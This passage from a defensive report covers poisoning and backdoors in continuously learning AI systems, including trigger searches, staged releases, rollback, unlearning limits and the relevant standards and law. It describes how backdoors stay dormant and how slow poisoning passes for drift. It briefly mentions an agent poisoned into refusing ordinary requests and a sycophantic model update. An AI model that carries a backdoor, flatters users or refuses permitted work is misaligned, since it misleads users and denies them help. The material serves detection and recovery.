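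Separate scores for each user group can reveal other problems. An attack that affects only customers who write in Polish won't show up in 5,000 English questions. Testing every subject in four languages would take 20,000 questions, so the retailer might use all four only for questions about refunds, account access and product safety. It should also limit who can edit the reference set, since anyone who changes a "correct" answer can hide an attack or block a good update.

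### Comparing old and new answers

The retailer can also give the old and new checkpoints the same recent customer questions and look at the answers that changed. It doesn't need a list of correct answers to do this. If 40 changed answers all recommend the same unfamiliar repair company, a reviewer can see the pattern even if no test question mentions repairs.

The test questions should include many ordinary requests as well as attacks. Noor and Jiang made an agent refuse ordinary requests by poisoning its defensive rules, and a test of attacks alone would have missed this.

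Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one misses slow attacks. Suppose an attacker raises the share of wrong refund answers by one percentage point a week, and the retailer investigates any rise of three points. The retailer would never investigate if it compared each checkpoint only with last week's, but would do so after three weeks if it used a checkpoint from before the attack as the baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, similarly suggests periodically testing live models against expected or historical results, especially if they learn continuously.

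The speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, says that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. However, the "Boiling Frog" attack works by looking like drift, and a newspaper report about a dangerous kettle can change honest conversations overnight. An operator who used this rule to decide what to investigate would tend to miss attackers who work slowly.

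### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion phrases. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour. Running the model on real traffic can reveal the backdoor only if the traffic contains the trigger, and the attacker can wait until after the release to use it. Even a tester who knows the trigger can miss a backdoor that clean training has made dormant, as in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues.

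*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a more efficient way to search for triggers, using a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. It then looks for phrases that produce unusual patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models. It needs the model's weights, which the retailer has, and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It is less suited to a backdoor that produces subtly insecure code in many different forms, and it can't detect an attack that has no trigger.

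Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 also gives little reason to rely on a single test. The rating attack by Hillel and colleagues barely changed scores on a general benchmark, and the data-based defences that Draganov and colleagues tried did not reliably stop their own attack. The Australian Signals Directorate considers prevention often more effective than detection for risks in training data, and warns that it is hard to verify how well many new security tools work.

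An operator can measure how well its tests detect poisoning by having one team secretly poison some copies of the model while another tries to identify them. If the testers find 14 of 20 attacks, their true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 46% and 88%. The result is little evidence of how well they would detect attacks the first team didn't think of. The operator must also keep the poisoned copies out of the live service.

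### Releasing an update in stages

The retailer can release each update in five stages. The stop conditions below are examples that it would have to adjust to its own data:

| Stage | What the retailer does | What it can miss | Example of a stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Runs the trusted reference set, with scores by subject and user group | Anything the questions don't cover | A subject loses three correct answers |
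| Comparison | Compares old and new answers to recent questions | Changes that look like improvements | Reviewers can't explain a change in refund or safety advice |
| Parallel running | Sends copies of live questions to the new checkpoint but doesn't show its answers to customers | Customers' reactions, and triggers nobody has used yet | The new checkpoint approves many more refunds than the old one |
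| Small release | Serves the new checkpoint to 1% of accounts | Faults in rarely discussed subjects | Many more customers ask for a human agent |
| Full release | Serves everyone and keeps the previous checkpoint ready | Slow changes | Staff confirm one serious wrong answer |

During parallel running, the new checkpoint must not be able to act on its answers, or a customer might receive two refunds, one from each version. The retailer can give the new checkpoint simulated tools that record its attempted actions.

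A small release is much better at finding widespread faults than at finding narrow poisoning. One per cent of the retailer's 50,000 active accounts is 500 accounts, which have about 2,000 conversations a week. If customers across all accounts normally ask about the poisoned kettle 100 times a week, only about one of those 2,000 conversations will be about it, and there is a 37% chance that none will. With 10% of accounts, the retailer could expect ten such conversations a week, but 5,000 customers would be using the poisoned checkpoint.

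The retailer should choose the accounts for the small release at random. An attacker with 50 accounts would on average have less than one in a random group of 500. If the retailer asked for volunteers, the attacker could enter all 50, make up 10% of the group and praise the poisoned answers. The small release should also be short, because while it lasts, an attacker with several accounts can compare two checkpoints.

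Staff should write down the conditions for stopping a release before they see any results, and decide who can stop one at night or at the weekend. Doubts that a tester can't fully explain, like those about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, should also be grounds for delaying a release.

### How much a system releases before anyone notices

How many updates an operator ships before discovering an attack depends on how often it releases them:

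| Time until discovery | Released every five hours | Released daily | Released weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 5 | 1 | At most 1 |
| 72 hours | About 14 | 3 | At most 1 |
| 4 weeks | About 134 | 28 | 4 |

Composer had a five-hour update cycle. The number of people who receive bad answers may be similar across the columns, since a poisoned weekly checkpoint can also serve customers for the full 72 hours. But with 14 updates, the attacker can see the result of each attempt and try again. Later updates may also train on conversations in which the poisoned model gave honest users bad answers, so the fault can spread into data that the attacker never touched.

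Frequent releases also make it easier to run out of clean checkpoints. An operator that saves a checkpoint every five hours and keeps only the latest ten can go back 50 hours, which isn't enough if a problem takes 72 hours to discover. It could instead keep every checkpoint for two weeks and one a day for several months. But a fast release process can also deliver a repaired model sooner, if the operator doesn't skip the tests.

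Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually received users' feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. This feedback can quickly show that programmers dislike a new checkpoint's edits, but a security flaw in code they accept may remain hidden for months. The operator could train every five hours and release only once a day, but the training data would then come from an older version of the model, which Cursor wanted to avoid.

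### Recovering from a poisoned update

Once the retailer suspects poisoning, it can recover in this order:

1. Freeze learning. Staff stop all training, preserve the logs and return the service to an earlier checkpoint. If they don't trust any recent checkpoint, human agents can take over the affected subject.
2. Find the first affected checkpoint. Staff write a test that exposes the bad answer and run it on stored checkpoints. With 15 candidates, they can test the middle one, discard half and repeat, which takes at most four tests if the fault never disappears once it has appeared.
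3. Remove the source's data. Provenance records identify every example from the suspect accounts, including paraphrases that the retailer generated from them.
4. Retrain from a clean state, using a checkpoint from before the source's first contribution and the data that remains.
5. Verify the result. The new checkpoint has to pass the test for the original fault, all the usual release tests and another staged release.

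The first checkpoint that gives the bad answer may not be the first poisoned one, because poisoned data can alter a model before the effect shows in its answers. If the fault appears in week 10 but the attacker's accounts sent their first conversations in week 6, the retailer should go back to the checkpoint from the end of week 5. It then has to retrain on about a million conversations from weeks 6 to 10, minus those it removes.

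Removing the attacker's accounts is not always enough. If the poisoned assistant offered refunds too readily, honest customers probably gave those answers a thumbs-up. Each provenance record names the checkpoint that generated the answer, so the retailer can also exclude refund conversations from affected checkpoints.

These searches only work if the records are reliable. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, so that old entries can't be altered. They also tell operators to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop the run and audit the database if the check fails. An operator that has to delete personal data can keep the text outside the ledger and store only a code and the processing history inside it. Staff also need to apply any deletions made since week 5, because the old checkpoint may have learned from data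 that customers have since removed.

### Why restoring the weights is not enough

Restoring old weights removes what the model has learned since they were saved, but leaves the poisoned records in storage. For example, if 3,000 attack points moved the running-centre detector's centre by three radii, an operator can put the centre back where it started. But if the detector then processes the same points again, its centre will move by three radii again.

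How soon this happens depends on which data the retailer trains on. If it uses the last 13 weeks of conversations, a poisoned week returns in every update until that week is more than 13 weeks old. If it uses only each new week, the old records stay out, but the attacker can send more from the same accounts.

Poison can also remain in other parts of the system. A reward model trained on false ratings will keep giving high scores to the attacker's preferred answers even after the retailer restores the assistant. The operator therefore has to restore clean, matching versions of the main model, the reward model, the training data, any stored rules or memories, and any filters that learn from live data.

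### What machine unlearning can do

Machine unlearning means making a trained model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. The reliable way to do this is to retrain without the data. Dividing the data among several models can reduce the amount of retraining. If the retailer uses 50 models that vote, and randomly assigns each account to one of them, it can remove one account by retraining one model. Removing an attacker's 50 accounts would mean retraining about 32 models, because the random assignment would spread the accounts across that many.

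Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. For example, they might train the model to predict the unwanted examples less accurately while staying good at the rest. This takes much less computation, and has worked in some tests of whether a model still recognises or reproduces deleted data. But an example can still influence a model's other answers even when the model can no longer repeat it.

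*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. An operator can still try unlearning as a temporary measure while preparing a retrained model, but shouldn't accept the method's usual success scores as evidence that the poison is gone.

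All these methods require the operator to find the poisoned records. If the attacker sent 250 and the operator finds only 200, the remaining 50 may still be enough to give the retrained model the backdoor. The operator therefore has to test the retrained model for the backdoor as well as count the deleted records.

Adding clean data does not reliably counter poisoning. The NSA and its partners suggest outnumbering a small amount of poison with clean examples during training, but note that this can't repair a model that is already trained. Even during training, extra clean data did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Clean examples that pair the trigger with correct answers would help more, but the operator would first have to know the trigger.

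### Guidance and standards

The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, explains that the government's code is voluntary. The guide gives examples of how to follow the code but doesn't explain how to verify that an organisation has done so. Where the code tells organisations to do something "regularly", the guide takes this to mean continuously to weekly for high-risk systems, and quarterly or annually for lower-risk ones.

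The code became the basis for a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and then for a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation:

| Subject | ETSI's wording |
|---|---|
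| Repeat data checks when revising a model after user feedback or continuous learning | Shall |
| Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery | Shall |
| Tell users in advance about an intended model update | Shall |
| Treat a major update as a new version and repeat security testing | Should |
| Make sure that staff can restore a known good state | Should |
| Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes | Should |

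ETSI's wording leaves gaps for live learning. It doesn't define a "major" update, and a series of minor ones can change a model a great deal. However, ETSI separately requires security testing of all models released to users, and an assessor could reasonably apply this to every checkpoint. It requires operators to test their recovery plans but only recommends that they be able to restore a clean model. The requirement to announce updates is awkward for a five-hour cycle, which produces about 34 releases a week, and ETSI doesn't say whether one general notice would be enough.

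National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption does not make the standard law, though a contract could require it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports, so an operator can't assume that following the standard is enough to comply with EU law. ETSI has a companion specification for assessing conformity, which covers what Sotiropoulos left out.

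The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners is not binding either. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, only "encouraged" public bodies and infrastructure operators to review the guidance. It is stricter than ETSI's recommendation about major updates, though, because it calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for cleaning the data before every process that adjusts the model's parameters.

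### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties would normally apply to a bank's model for assessing loan applicants, but probably not to the retailer's support assistant.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. Suppose the bank retrains its model on repayment records. It has records only for people it approved, so if the model wrongly rejects applicants from one town, the bank never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as one way the data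 a model receives can shift without an attacker.

A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison the training data. The law doesn't specify a test or set a maximum poisoning rate, so providers have to justify their own choices.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It explains that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

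The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, and to undergo a new one after a substantial modification. Under *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, a change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

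The bank might state in advance that it will retrain every month on repayment records, keep the same inputs, and reject any update that raises the error rate for any age group by more than two percentage points. Monthly updates within those limits could then go ahead without a new assessment. If the bank started training on customers' complaints as well, it would probably have to reconsider whether it needed one. It would also be hard to argue that the provider had planned a change caused by poisoning.

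The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Submitting a plan is optional, and the FDA's guidance on writing one isn't binding. But a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow it, and a significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

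### Evidence an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for records of past releases and exercises, since a written policy shows only what the operator intended to do:

| What the operator claims | Evidence to request | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It tests updates as new models | Results for ten consecutive checkpoints, including rejected ones, by subject and user group | The operator has only average scores |
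| Its tests can detect poisoning | Results of exercises in which testers didn't know which models were poisoned | The testers knew the attack or its trigger |
| It can stop a bad release | Dated stop conditions, names of people on call and the log of a real or practice stop | Staff changed the thresholds after seeing the results |
| It can trace its data | The full history of a training example that the assessor picks at random | Nobody can link paraphrases to the original conversation |
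| It can recover | A dated exercise showing the records removed, the clean state used, the time taken and the later test results | Staff restored old weights but didn't remove any data |
| Its updates stay within an approved plan | The plan's limits and each release's results against them | The plan allows any change that improves performance |

The assessor should also compare how long the operator keeps checkpoints and provenance records with how long it takes to find attacks. If the retailer has previously needed eight weeks to identify a group of fraudulent accounts, keeping four weeks of checkpoints is not enough. Keeping checkpoints and records longer increases the privacy risk, so the operator should be able to explain the period it chose and show who has access to them.

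As a practical test, the assessor can choose an old account and ask staff to remove its influence in an isolated copy of the system. Staff would have to find all the account's records and every training example derived from them, choose a checkpoint from before the account's first contribution, retrain, and run the release tests. The assessor can time the exercise and then search the new training set for anything staff missed.
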